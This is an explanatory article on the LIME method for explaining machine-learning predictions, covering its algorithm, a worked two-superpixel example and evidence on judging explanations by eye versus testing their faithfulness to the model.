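# LIME explanations: judging them by eye and testing them against the model

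## How LIME explains a single prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) explains individual predictions of machine-learning models. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) and tried it on models that classify texts and images. To explain a prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input, records the model's output for each copy, and fits a simple formula to the results. The user sees the formula's largest terms, such as a few words of a document or a few patches of a photograph, each with a number for how far it raised or lowered the output.

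LIME is one of the most popular methods of its kind. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025) report in *Which LIME should I trust?* that 21,343 papers had cited the original LIME paper as of January 2025. New applications keep appearing. For example, *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) uses LIME to examine three models for lung cancer diagnosis.

A black-box model is one whose outputs a person can query but whose inner workings are unknown or too complex to read. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, point out that a modern neural network has so many parameters that someone who can look up every one will still struggle to explain a particular prediction. LIME needs only the outputs, so it is "model-agnostic", meaning it works on any model. It fits a simple formula, called the surrogate, that imitates the black-box model near one input. The surrogate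 is usually linear, which means it adds up one number, called a coefficient, for each piece of the input that is present. Users read each coefficient as the importance of that piece.

### What a local explanation claims

*LIME*, an April 2016 blog post by one of the method's inventors, gives an example. The model was a random forest, which combined the outputs of 500 decision trees to distinguish newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It classified 92.4% of the test posts correctly. For one post it gave "atheism" a probability of 0.57, and LIME returned six words with their coefficients. They included "Host" and "NNTP", technical terms from the post's header, with coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the model's probability for atheism to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31.

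This is a claim about the model, not about atheism, and anyone who can run the model can check it by deleting the two words. The words have nothing to do with atheism, which was the point of the example. The claim is also local. *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's own popular introduction (2016), uses the example of a model that predicts flu. The symptoms that LIME highlights for one patient may describe the model well for similar patients, but probably not for patients in general.

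People judge such explanations by several standards, which the literature has often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a person. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued for keeping the two apart, since an explanation can have either one without the other. They gave the example of a system that learns to write explanations by copying the style of human ones. Its explanations will sound right, but nothing in the training ties them to the model's computation. Faithfulness is also harder to measure. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so researchers rely on proxies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because different proxies rest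 on different assumptions and their results can vary across tasks and models.

Local fidelity is a narrower concept, meaning how closely the surrogate's outputs match the model's over a stated region around the input. A computer can calculate it because it compares two sets of outputs. Stability is how little an explanation changes when someone recomputes it or slightly alters the input. *ABLE* (2025), a paper on a related method, counts both minor noise in the input and a new random seed, the number that starts the computer's random draws, as sources of change.

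### The algorithm

LIME explains a prediction in terms of pieces of the input that a person can recognise, called interpretable features. These can be whole words in a text, or superpixels (connected patches of similar pixels) in an image, and each is either on or off. The model itself may use a different representation. Many text classifiers convert words into long lists of numbers (word embeddings), and an image classifier typically takes in three colour values for each pixel. The original input, in the form the model accepts, is written x. The same input written as a string of ones and zeros, with one digit per interpretable feature, is x′. Every digit of x′ is one because the features are all taken from that input.

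LIME next creates perturbed samples by repeatedly switching off some of the features at random. Each sample has two forms, a string z′ that marks which features remain on and a version z that the model can process. For the sentence "I hate this movie", the 2016 blog post lists "I hate movie", "I this movie", "I movie" and "I hate" among the possible samples. In the original paper, the procedure first randomly chooses how many features to keep, then which ones, so the samples range from near copies of the input to ones that retain almost nothing of it.

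LIME then queries the model on every sample and stores the output f(z). In classification, f(z) is usually the probability of one class, so each class the user wants to understand needs its own surrogate. The running time depends on the number of samples and how long the model takes to process each one. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues could explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees in under three seconds, using 5,000 samples on an ordinary laptop. Explaining a prediction of Inception, Google's image classifier, took around ten minutes.

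A sample that has lost most of its features tells little about the model's behaviour near the original input, so each sample receives a weight according to its proximity:

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here D(x, z) is the distance between the input and the sample, and σ is the kernel width, which controls how fast the weight falls with distance. An exact copy has a weight of 1. At a distance equal to σ the weight is about 0.37, and at twice that distance it is about 0.02. The user or the software must set σ, and Mardaoui and Garreau (2021), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, knew of no principled way to choose it.

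The standard software takes a shortcut by measuring distance between the on/off strings, ignoring how different the two texts or images are in themselves. In *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) show that for images the weight depends only on the number of superpixels that are off, so hiding a patch of empty sky lowers a sample's weight as much as hiding a face. At the default width, their formula for the software's weights (which has 2σ² where the original has σ²) gives a sample a weight of 0.98 if a tenth of its superpixels are off, 0.50 if half are off, and 0.02 if nine tenths are off.

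The last computation is the fit. LIME looks for the surrogate that best matches the stored outputs while staying short enough to read. In its general form the problem is:

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

The symbols mean the following.

- ξ(x) is the explanation of the model's output for the input x.
- G is the family of simple models that LIME may choose from, and g is one member of it. "Argmin" picks the g for which the bracket is smallest.
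- f is the black-box model.
- πₓ is the weighting by proximity to x.
- L is the loss, a measure of how badly g imitates f on the samples that πₓ counts as near.
- Ω(g) is the complexity penalty, a measure of how hard g is to read.

G could contain decision trees as well as linear formulas. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) calls trees a typical choice, and most research on variants of LIME has concentrated on this part. The 2016 paper settled on linear surrogates of the form g(z′) = w · z′, where w is the list of coefficients and the dot means that each coefficient counts if its feature is on. The loss is a weighted sum of squared errors over the set Z of all perturbed samples:

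L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

For each sample, LIME squares the difference between the model's output and the surrogate's, multiplies the result by the sample's weight, and adds it to the total. An error on a near copy of the input therefore adds much more to the total than the same error on a distant sample.

The penalty Ω(g) is zero when g has at most K non-zero coefficients and infinite when it has more, so the surrogate can use at most K features. Finding the exact optimum under this limit is impractical, so Ribeiro and colleagues approximate it with a two-stage method they call K-Lasso. They first select K features using the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to exactly zero. Then they refit those features by weighted least squares, which minimises L alone. K was 10 in their simulated experiments and 6 in one of the experiments with people.

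The LIME package differs from the 2016 paper in small ways that change the numbers. According to its documentation, the default fit is ridge regression, a version of least squares that shrinks all coefficients slightly towards zero. The shrinkage hardly matters in ordinary use. Garreau and Mardaoui argue that with 1,000 samples and about 100 superpixels, the result is close to plain least squares. If the user asks for six features or fewer, the package adds features to the surrogate one at a time. For longer explanations, it fits all features once and keeps those with the largest weights. The package also fits an intercept, a constant w₀ added whichever features are on, whereas the paper's formula has none.

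Finally, LIME displays the largest coefficients. For a text, the user sees coloured words and a bar chart. For an image, the software by default shows the five superpixels with the highest positive coefficients, and the user has to request those that count against the class. The fitting routine also returns the intercept, the surrogate's output for the original input, and a score for the quality of the fit, but the highlighted image doesn't show them.

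Every part of this procedure can be changed, and some changes produce methods with other names. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats LIME as a general scheme in which any sampling rule and any weighting will yield a set of coefficients, and different weightings yield different coefficients. One particular weighting, without a penalty, gives KernelSHAP, a well-known alternative to LIME. Its coefficients are Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a joint gain among players.

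### Text, images and tables

The three versions in the software share the fit and differ mainly in their features and samples.

In the text version of LIME, each distinct word is a feature. According to Mardaoui and Garreau, LIME first draws the number of words to remove, with every number from one to the number of distinct words in the document equally likely, and then draws which words to remove. Removing a word removes all its occurrences, so a review that contains "good" ten times loses all ten. This suits models that ignore word order. For other models, the user can make each word position a separate feature, and the software then replaces each removed word with a placeholder.

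LIME first divides an image into regions called superpixels, since an image has no ready-made units like the words in a text. By default it uses quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position. For each sample, LIME keeps or removes each superpixel independently with probability one half. It fills a removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour by default, but the user can choose a fixed colour instead, and the choice affects the coefficients. Applied work often keeps these defaults. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, for example, used quickshift and 1,000 samples per image. It also used the same superpixels for all three of its models so that their explanations would be comparable.

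The version for tables departs furthest from the idea of switching pieces off, because a patient's age cannot be absent as a word can. LIME therefore cuts each numerical column into four ranges, or bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. The interpretable feature is whether a value falls in the same bin as the input's. A user reads, for instance, that "feature 3 being between 1.5 and 7.8" matters. As Garreau and von Luxburg explain, LIME creates each perturbed sample by picking a random bin in every column, then drawing a random value within that bin from a bell curve cut off at the bin's edges. The feature is on if the bin is the input's own, which happens a quarter of the time. A sample can have every feature on and still differ from the input, since its values are new draws from the same ranges. For columns of categories, LIME draws each category with its frequency in the training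 data, and the feature is on if the category matches the input's.

The default settings in the LIME documentation also differ. Cosine distance depends on the angle between two on/off strings, and Euclidean distance here is the square root of the number of features that are off.

| | Text | Images | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable feature | distinct word | superpixel | range of values in a column |
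| When off | word deleted throughout | average colour fills the patch | value comes from another range |
| Perturbed samples | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Distance | cosine | cosine | Euclidean |
| Kernel width | 25, with distances multiplied by 100 | 0.25 | 0.75 × √(number of columns) |
| Maximum number of features | 10 | 100,000, in practice all | 10 |

### A worked example

The procedure is simple enough to do by hand when an image has only two superpixels, A and B. Suppose the model outputs 1 if both are present and 0 otherwise, as a detector might for a shape that lies half in A and half in B. Suppose also that each of the four possible on/off samples occurs once and that all four have equal weight, as they would under a very wide kernel. The surrogate is g = w₀ + w₁·A + w₂·B, where w₀ is the intercept and A and B are 1 when the superpixel is on and 0 when it is off.

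For a balanced set of samples like this one, the least-squares coefficient of a superpixel is the model's average output with it on minus the average output with it off. The outputs are 1 and 0 with A on, which average 0.5, and both are 0 with A off, so w₁ = 0.5. By symmetry, w₂ = 0.5. The surrogate's average output must equal the model's, which is 0.25. Each superpixel is on half the time and contributes 0.25 on average, so the intercept is w₀ = 0.25 − 0.25 − 0.25 = −0.25.

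| A | B | Model's output | Surrogate's output | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| on | off | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| off | on | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| off | off | 0 | −0.25 | 0.25 |

The surrogate is wrong on all four samples, including the original image, where it gives 0.75 and the model gives 1. The usual summary of such errors is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the surrogate reproduces:

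R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²

The upper sum is the loss from before. The lower sum is the loss of a surrogate that ignores the features and always outputs f̄, the weighted average of the model's outputs. An R² of 1 means a perfect match, and an R² of 0 means that the surrogate does no better than that constant. In the example, the upper sum is 4 × 0.25² = 0.25 and the lower sum is 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75, so R² is 1 − 0.25/0.75, or 2/3. Some applied studies use this score to measure fidelity. *An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (2026), which applies LIME to energy systems, averages it over all its test cases.

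The explanation would highlight A and B with 0.5 each. It correctly shows that the two superpixels matter equally, but a coefficient of 0.5 implies that hiding one superpixel lowers the output by 0.5, and hiding either one actually lowers it from 1 to 0. More samples would not help, since the table already contains all four possible ones. In a linear formula, switching on B adds the same amount whether A is on or off. In this model, it adds 1 when A is on and nothing when A is off, so no choice of intercept and two coefficients can fit all four rows.

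The gap grows when the model needs more superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that for a detector whose shape spreads over p superpixels, a wide kernel gives each of them a coefficient of about (1/2)^(p − 1), and they confirmed this on images of handwritten digits. A shape inside a single superpixel gets a coefficient of 1, which is correct. With three superpixels, each gets 0.25. The surrogate fitted to the eight equally weighted samples, as above, then gives 0.5 for an image on which the model gives 1, and R² falls to 3/7. Dropping the intercept, as in the 2016 formula, changes the coefficients in the two-superpixel example from 1/2 to 1/3, with the same model and samples.

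### What the 2016 paper required of an explanation

Ribeiro and colleagues named two essential criteria for explanations, which correspond to the two terms of their objective. One is that an explanation must be interpretable, meaning that it shows how the input relates to the output in a form its user can understand. They did not consider every linear model interpretable, since nobody can make sense of a prediction that rests on thousands of coefficients. Interpretability also depends on the audience, as a specialist may be comfortable with a small Bayesian network while a layperson would do better with a short list of weighted features.

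"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, also requires an explanation to be locally faithful, meaning it must match how the model behaves near the input. Local fidelity measures this property. The paper does not require complete faithfulness, which it describes as often impossible without fully describing the model. A locally faithful explanation also may not hold for the model as a whole, because a feature that decides one case may be unimportant in others.

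They acknowledged that LIME could fail the second criterion. The chosen features can't express some kinds of behaviour. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of present or absent superpixels will explain it. And if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. As a safeguard, they proposed estimating the surrogate's faithfulness on the perturbed samples and showing the user that estimate. In the example with two superpixels, the user would then see an R² of 2/3 next to the highlighted image.

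## How LIME explanations have been judged by eye

The 2016 paper proposed giving users an estimate of the surrogate's faithfulness, but its most striking examples rely instead on a person looking at the highlighted words or superpixels and finding that they make sense. Accepting an explanation, or the method behind it, because its output looks right to people is called perceptual validation. Researchers have done this in several ways, from glancing at one photograph to running experiments with hundreds of people, and some of these provide much better evidence than others.

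### A guitar and a newsgroup

In their 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues gave Inception a photograph of a dog and an acoustic guitar. The network's three most probable classes were electric guitar (0.32), acoustic guitar (0.24) and Labrador (0.21). They ran LIME for each class with a limit of ten superpixels, and greyed out everything except the superpixels that counted towards the class. They wrote that what the network picked up on was "quite natural to humans". The explanation for electric guitar highlighted the fretboard, which would account for the network mistaking an acoustic guitar for an electric one. They concluded that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top class was wrong, because it shows that the classifier is not behaving unreasonably.

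A natural-looking explanation is evidence of a reasonable model only if the explanation describes the model. A fretboard is a sensible clue to a guitar, but readers can't tell from the picture whether Inception used it. LIME queried the network on many copies of the photograph with the fretboard hidden, but the published figure shows neither the network's outputs for those copies nor the quality of the fit.

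In the paper's main text example, by contrast, the explanation led Ribeiro and colleagues to distrust the model. The task is the same newsgroup task as in the 2016 blog post, but the classifier is a support vector machine, another standard type, which was 94% accurate on test posts. LIME again highlighted irrelevant header words, including "Posting" and "Host". Ribeiro and colleagues also had some evidence besides the explanation. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts belong to the atheism class. These figures don't prove that the classifier used the word, but they do show that the word would help a classifier trained on these posts identify the atheism class. This makes the example stronger than the guitar one. In both cases, though, people used their knowledge of the subject to judge the model and accepted the explanation without testing it.

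### The husky and wolf study

For their next example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a bad classifier on purpose. They picked 20 photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They used part of the Inception network to turn each photograph into numbers, then trained a logistic regression (a simple linear classifier) on those numbers to tell wolves from huskies. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

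The researchers then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had each taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had labelled a wolf without snow a husky and a husky in snow a wolf. The students said whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same questions. Three independent evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, the background or something equivalent as a feature the model might be using.

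| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

After seeing the explanations, the share of students who trusted the classifier fell from 37% to 11%, and the share who mentioned snow rose from 44% to 93%. The students also became much more certain that the classifier relied on snow. Those who had mentioned snow before seeing the explanations had all suggested other patterns too.

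The sample was small, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged, but the design was a bigger limitation. They knew the right answer beforehand, because they had built the flaw into the training photographs and confirmed it on 60 others. Every student saw explanations that pointed to this flaw, and none saw a wrong one, such as an explanation that highlighted the animal's face although the classifier relied on snow. Also, no group looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look. The two mistakes were a strong hint, and 12 students had already mentioned snow before seeing any explanations. Still, a second look seems unlikely to account for 13 more.

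The study is good evidence that people with some training will notice a flaw and lower their trust when a correct explanation reveals it. It is also a small success for LIME, which highlighted snow in a classifier that did depend on snow. The study doesn't show that people can tell a correct explanation from an incorrect one, because none of the students had to do so. An explanation that wrongly highlighted the animals' faces would have looked more sensible than the correct one, and might well have raised trust in a flawed classifier.

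### Crowd workers who chose and repaired a classifier

Two larger experiments in the 2016 paper did more than ask for people's opinions. The participants, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, knew the basics of religion but were not experts in machine learning. They worked with the newsgroup posts on atheism and Christianity. Ribeiro and colleagues trained one classifier on the original posts and another after removing by hand many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. To find out which classifier was better, the researchers collected 819 web pages about each subject.

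| | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on the new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned classifier | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse classifier had the higher accuracy on the usual test data. In the first experiment, each worker compared explanations of both classifiers side by side, for at most six documents and with at most six words per explanation, and then chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Some workers saw explanations from LIME, and others saw the output of a simpler "greedy" method, which keeps removing the word that contributes most to the predicted class until the prediction changes. The researchers chose the documents either at random or with submodular pick, a procedure for selecting documents whose explanations together cover as many important words as possible.

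Each of the four combinations had 100 workers, and the workers were good at identifying the better classifier in all four. They did better with LIME than with the greedy method, and much better with submodular pick than with random documents.

This is firmer evidence than the husky study because there was an independent measure of the right answer and a rival method for comparison. But the greedy method also led workers to the right classifier, even though it had recovered fewer of the important features in the paper's recall test, which used models simple enough to read directly. The task doesn't require a very accurate explanation, because a worker only has to notice that one list is full of header words and the other has words about religion. The worker can make the same choice without knowing which header word matters most or by how much.

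In the second experiment, workers repaired the worse classifier. Each worker looked at ten documents with ten highlighted words apiece and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the classifier. Ten workers in the first round produced ten classifiers. Five new workers then revised each of these, producing 50, and a final round produced 250. The workers judged the words by their meaning alone and did not know that the web pages existed. Even so, accuracy on the web pages improved. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average, or just under 11 minutes for all three.

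The workers also often agreed on which words to remove. With submodular pick, they removed about 200 words on average over the three rounds. At least half of the workers selected 174 of these, and every worker selected 68.

The repair experiment comes closer to testing the explanations themselves. If LIME had listed words that the classifier ignored, deleting them would have changed little. However, the experiment compared only two ways of choosing documents, and both used LIME to explain them. No group worked from anything simpler, such as a list of the most frequent words in each class. "Posting" would have been near the top of such a list, so the list might have worked nearly as well.

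Ribeiro and colleagues give good reasons for wanting an aid of this kind. They cite an earlier study in which people examined many of a classifier's mistakes on the newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. They add that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this task that would not generalise. Judging an explanation by eye can reveal a bad model when accuracy figures and raw data do not. The newsgroup experiments are good evidence for that use of LIME, but they provide much less evidence about what to conclude when an explanation shows nothing odd.

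### Scoring the overlap with human annotations

Experiments with people are slow. A faster way to apply the same standard is to have an expert draw a box around the object in each image, or trace its outline to make a mask, and let a computer score how well the highlighted region matches the drawing. Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, call such scores alignment metrics because they measure how well an explanation aligns with what people already know.

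The most common one for masks is intersection over union:

IoU = |X ∩ A| / |X ∪ A|

X is the set of highlighted pixels, A is the set of pixels the expert marked, and the vertical bars count pixels. If LIME highlights 100 pixels, the expert marks 100, and the two sets share 50, they cover 150 pixels in total and the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. A perfect match scores 1. LIME gives each superpixel a number, so somebody has to choose a cut-off for what counts as highlighted before calculating the IoU.

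The pointing game is a simpler test that checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside the box or mask. The score is the percentage of images on which it does. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes it as a way to measure plausibility. In its results, a baseline that always points to the centre of the image scores 27.8%, while one of the oldest gradient-based methods scores 37.7%. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a method can score well above zero without any information about the model.

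Researchers still score LIME in these ways. *Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME* (2025) compares the regions LIME highlighted with tumour masks that radiologists drew on 100 MRI scans. The mean IoU was 0.61, which the paper presents as support for the relevance of LIME's explanations. Grad-CAM, which uses a network's internal signals to make a heatmap, scored higher at 0.68. Neither number measures whether the network's answer would have changed without the highlighted tissue.

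In *Explainability Methods for AI-Assisted Diagnosis of Lymph Node Metastases in Digital Pathology*, Costa da Silva (2026) scored five methods by how well their maps overlapped with pathologists' annotations on 2,847 patches of lymph node tissue. An earlier study had compared LIME's maps with annotations only by eye, which he considered a fundamental limitation. Two of the five methods were versions of LIME. One averages the maps from three ways of cutting an image into superpixels, and the other adds up the maps from seven grids of squares. He also ran removal tests, which delete the features an explanation ranks highest and record how the model's output changes. The overlap scores below are for the most accurate of his three networks, and the removal scores are averages over all three. Higher is better in both columns.

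| Method | Overlap with pathologists (IoU) | Removal score |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| LIME, three segmentations | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| SHAP | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| LIME, square grids | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.38 | 0.44 |

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, came third for overlap and first in the removal test. The other four methods ranked in the same order on both measures. On this task, then, agreement with experts was a fair guide to the removal score, but the method that agreed most with experts did not score best in the removal test.

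Costa da Silva computed the overlap only for tumour patches that the network had classified correctly, reasoning that a pathologist's outline is no meaningful reference for an incorrect prediction. This is sensible, but it excludes the cases in which the network is most likely to have relied on the wrong part of the image and a user most needs an accurate explanation. He also excluded maps in which less than 5% of the pixels were above the cut-off.

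The scoring rule can matter as much as the method. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) tests LIME with 80 superpixels per image on 565 photographs, using a vision transformer, a type of neural network for images. LIME scored 89.7% in the pointing game, behind only KernelSHAP at 96.1%. But both methods give every pixel in a superpixel the same score, so all the pixels in the top region tie for first place, and the usual rule counts a hit if any of them lies inside the mask. When the researchers instead drew a single pixel from the region, KernelSHAP fell behind one of their own methods, which had scored only 85.5% under the usual rule.

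*Det-LIME* (2026) adapts LIME to software that detects animals in photographs. It compares the new version with ordinary LIME and two other variants, using an attribution ratio and a hit rate for the most salient point. It scored the three older methods on 2,720 detected penguins but the new one on only 2,450. If the omitted detections, about a tenth of the total, were the hard ones, some of the new method's advantage comes from leaving them out.

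An overlap score depends on the model as well as the explanation, so a low score could mean a bad explanation or an accurate explanation of a bad network. Costa da Silva found that more accurate networks had higher overlap, with a rank correlation of 0.81 over 15 combinations of network and method. He took this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned medically relevant features. That may be right, but the 15 combinations involve only three networks.

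Wang and Wang built a case in which the second reading is certain. They trained a sparse linear classifier, one that uses few pixels, to recognise handwritten digits. Its output can be explained exactly without LIME, because each pixel contributes its value times its weight. This exact explanation scored 100% in the pointing game. They then changed the weights of the pixel in the top left corner so that it contributed most to the score of every digit. All ten scores rose by the same amount, so the classifier's answers did not change and its accuracy stayed at 79.51%. The explanation was still exact, but its pointing-game score dropped to zero.

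The example is artificial, since a pixel that raises all the scores equally never decides which digit wins. The husky classifier is a more natural example of the same problem. LIME's explanation correctly highlighted the snow. Compared with an outline of the animal, it would have scored close to zero, while an explanation that wrongly highlighted the face would have scored well. Wang and Wang argue that the purpose of explanations is to find such mismatches between a model and human knowledge. A score that penalises these mismatches therefore works against the most valuable use of LIME.

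*Playing the Network Backward* also distinguishes the two standards and warns that agreement with a mask is not faithfulness. Its researchers tuned one of their own methods twice, once for agreement with masks and once for removal tests. The first version placed 71% of its attribution inside the masks and the second only 55%, but the second did better in the removal tests. Choosing settings by overlap can therefore produce neater pictures that are less faithful to the model.

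### What researchers and practitioners do now

Some applied papers still rely on the pictures alone. *Convolutional automatic identification of B-lines and interstitial syndrome in lung ultrasound images* presents Grad-CAM and LIME plots with a caption stating that they "show clearly how the model focuses on the ROI", the region of interest to a doctor. For a scan that the model labelled "No Tumor", the brain tumour paper takes the highlighted structures as a sign of solid reasoning because they are parts of the brain and not background noise. A healthy scan has no tumour to outline, so there was no mask to check this interpretation against.

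Other papers make more careful claims. *Explainability-informed patient-disjoint evaluation of deep learning for plus disease*, a study of an eye disease in premature babies, shows four Grad-CAM heatmaps and calls them "qualitative anatomical plausibility aids". It states that they do not establish how the model reached its predictions, and that no specialist had marked the relevant regions for comparison.

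In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used methods like LIME to explain existing models. To find out how common each approach is, they asked respondents how they had checked that the explanations in a recent project were correct, allowing more than one answer.

| How respondents checked correctness | Share |
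|---|---|
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 44.1% |
| Ran sanity checks relevant to the problem | 38.2% |
| Used a clear quantitative metric | 35.3% |
| Ran a user study | 11.8% |
| Did not check, but explanations matched expectations | 14.7% |
| Did not check, and were not sure | 8.8% |

The most common answer, comparison with expert knowledge, is a form of perceptual validation. The last two rows add up to eight people (23.5%), five of whom expected their explanations to be correct because the explanations matched their existing beliefs. These respondents were not necessarily careless, since 44.1% of the whole group said, when asked about difficulties, that they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation.

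Published research looks more rigorous. Moshkovitz and colleagues also examined 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. Of these, 56% claimed to have tested faithfulness, and only 11% claimed a user study. The researchers had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, and its answers agreed with their own in 88% of a sample of 25. The 56% includes any paper that claimed a faithfulness test, regardless of the test's quality. Moshkovitz and colleagues also cite an earlier review in which one in three papers had evaluated explanations with anecdotal evidence alone.

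The two surveys are hard to compare. One covers papers that mostly propose new methods, and the other covers single projects by a small group, most of them academics. Neither is specifically about LIME, although 24 of the 34 respondents had used feature attribution, the family of methods to which LIME belongs. Still, the surveys suggest that tests of faithfulness are more common in research papers than in everyday use. When giving reasons for choosing a method, 52.9% of respondents cited ease of implementation or good documentation, 47.1% cited popularity, and only 29.4% cited rigorous research and testing.

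Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that studies with people measure whether explanations improve performance on a real task, rather than whether users find them plausible or satisfying. The newsgroup experiments of 2016 did roughly that. Satisfaction was common in the survey, where 44.1% of respondents reported that explanations had helped them significantly and another 32.4% moderately. But people who like such tools may have been more willing to answer, and the researchers point to earlier work in which practitioners were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

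## Why an explanation that looks right can misdescribe the model

In perceptual validation, a person looking at a highlighted photograph can't see how the model reached its answer, so they can only compare the highlighted patches with the ones they would have used themselves. Someone who knows dogs expects a dog classifier to use the muzzle and ears, and approves when those are highlighted.

The model may use something else, because training favours whatever cues produce right answers. For the husky classifier, the cue was snow. Wang and Wang give a more extreme case. They tested an image network called VGG-16 before any training, when its settings were still random. It classified 0.1% of a standard set of photographs correctly, about what guessing among 1,000 classes would achieve. They then altered each photograph, too slightly for a person to notice, to push the network towards the right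 answer. The untrained network now got 99.96% right, while a trained VGG-16 got 72.2% right on the ordinary photographs. Someone who saw only the pictures and the answers would assume that the untrained network recognised the objects.

A viewer's approval measures how well an explanation agrees with the viewer. Whether it also measures how faithful the explanation is to the model depends on the model. Wang and Wang describe the four possible cases.

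| | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Model uses sensible cues | looks right | looks wrong |
| Model uses odd cues | looks wrong | may look right or wrong |

Judging an explanation by eye works well when the model uses sensible evidence, but badly when it doesn't, because a correct explanation then looks wrong and an incorrect one may look right. Even when the evidence is sensible, this method can fail. If a model uses a dog's ears and the explanation highlights its muzzle, the explanation looks sensible but is unfaithful to the model.

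Suppose a classifier relies on the animal in 80 of 100 photographs and on the snow in the other 20. A reviewer who expects explanations to highlight the animal would approve 80 from a perfectly faithful method, but all 100 from a method that ignores the model and always highlights the animal. The second method's explanations would be wrong for the 20 photographs where the classifier relies on snow, which are the cases the reviewer needs to know about.

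### Human judgement and human labels

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve people's opinions of how good an explanation is. Checking an explanation requires understanding the model, and anyone who understood it well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write out the correct explanations to train an explanation method on.

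This argument applies better to ordinary users than to some researchers. In the husky study, the researchers could recognise a correct explanation only because they had built and tested the classifier themselves.

Jacovi and Goldberg also reject gold labels, the human annotations that serve as an answer key. These labels show what a person thinks the model should use. This problem is clearest when the model is wrong, since a method should explain wrong predictions as faithfully as right ones. If a classifier labels a harmless post hateful, annotators can't mark the words that justify the label because there are none, but something in the post still produced it. In the HateExplain benchmark, annotators highlight the text that could justify their own decisions. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists this benchmark under plausibility and treats faithfulness separately.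 Overlap scores for images have the same limitation.

Better decisions by people who use an explanation do not prove that it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg invented a system to show this. It highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is correct, and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users who see meaningful words highlighted accept the answer, while those who see highlighted commas become suspicious and overrule the model. People therefore do better with this system than without it, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

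No real explanation method can identify which answers are correct. However, Jacovi and Goldberg point out that explanations will help users to some degree if how plausible they look correlates at all with how well the model performs. For example, the crowd workers who compared two newsgroup classifiers in 2016 could have chosen correctly even if neither classifier had used the highlighted words.

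Helping users decide is worthwhile in itself, but some users also need an explanation that is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case. An odd-looking explanation would at least give the judge a reason to question the prediction.

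### Turning an impression into a testable claim

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that interpretability research as a whole relies too much on intuition. They say a striking graphic can make people feel strongly that they understand a network, whether or not the graphic represents it correctly. Researchers who inspect examples by eye can also select the ones that support their views, perhaps without meaning to. Leavitt and Morcos compare this to a Rorschach test, in which people find their own preoccupations in an inkblot.

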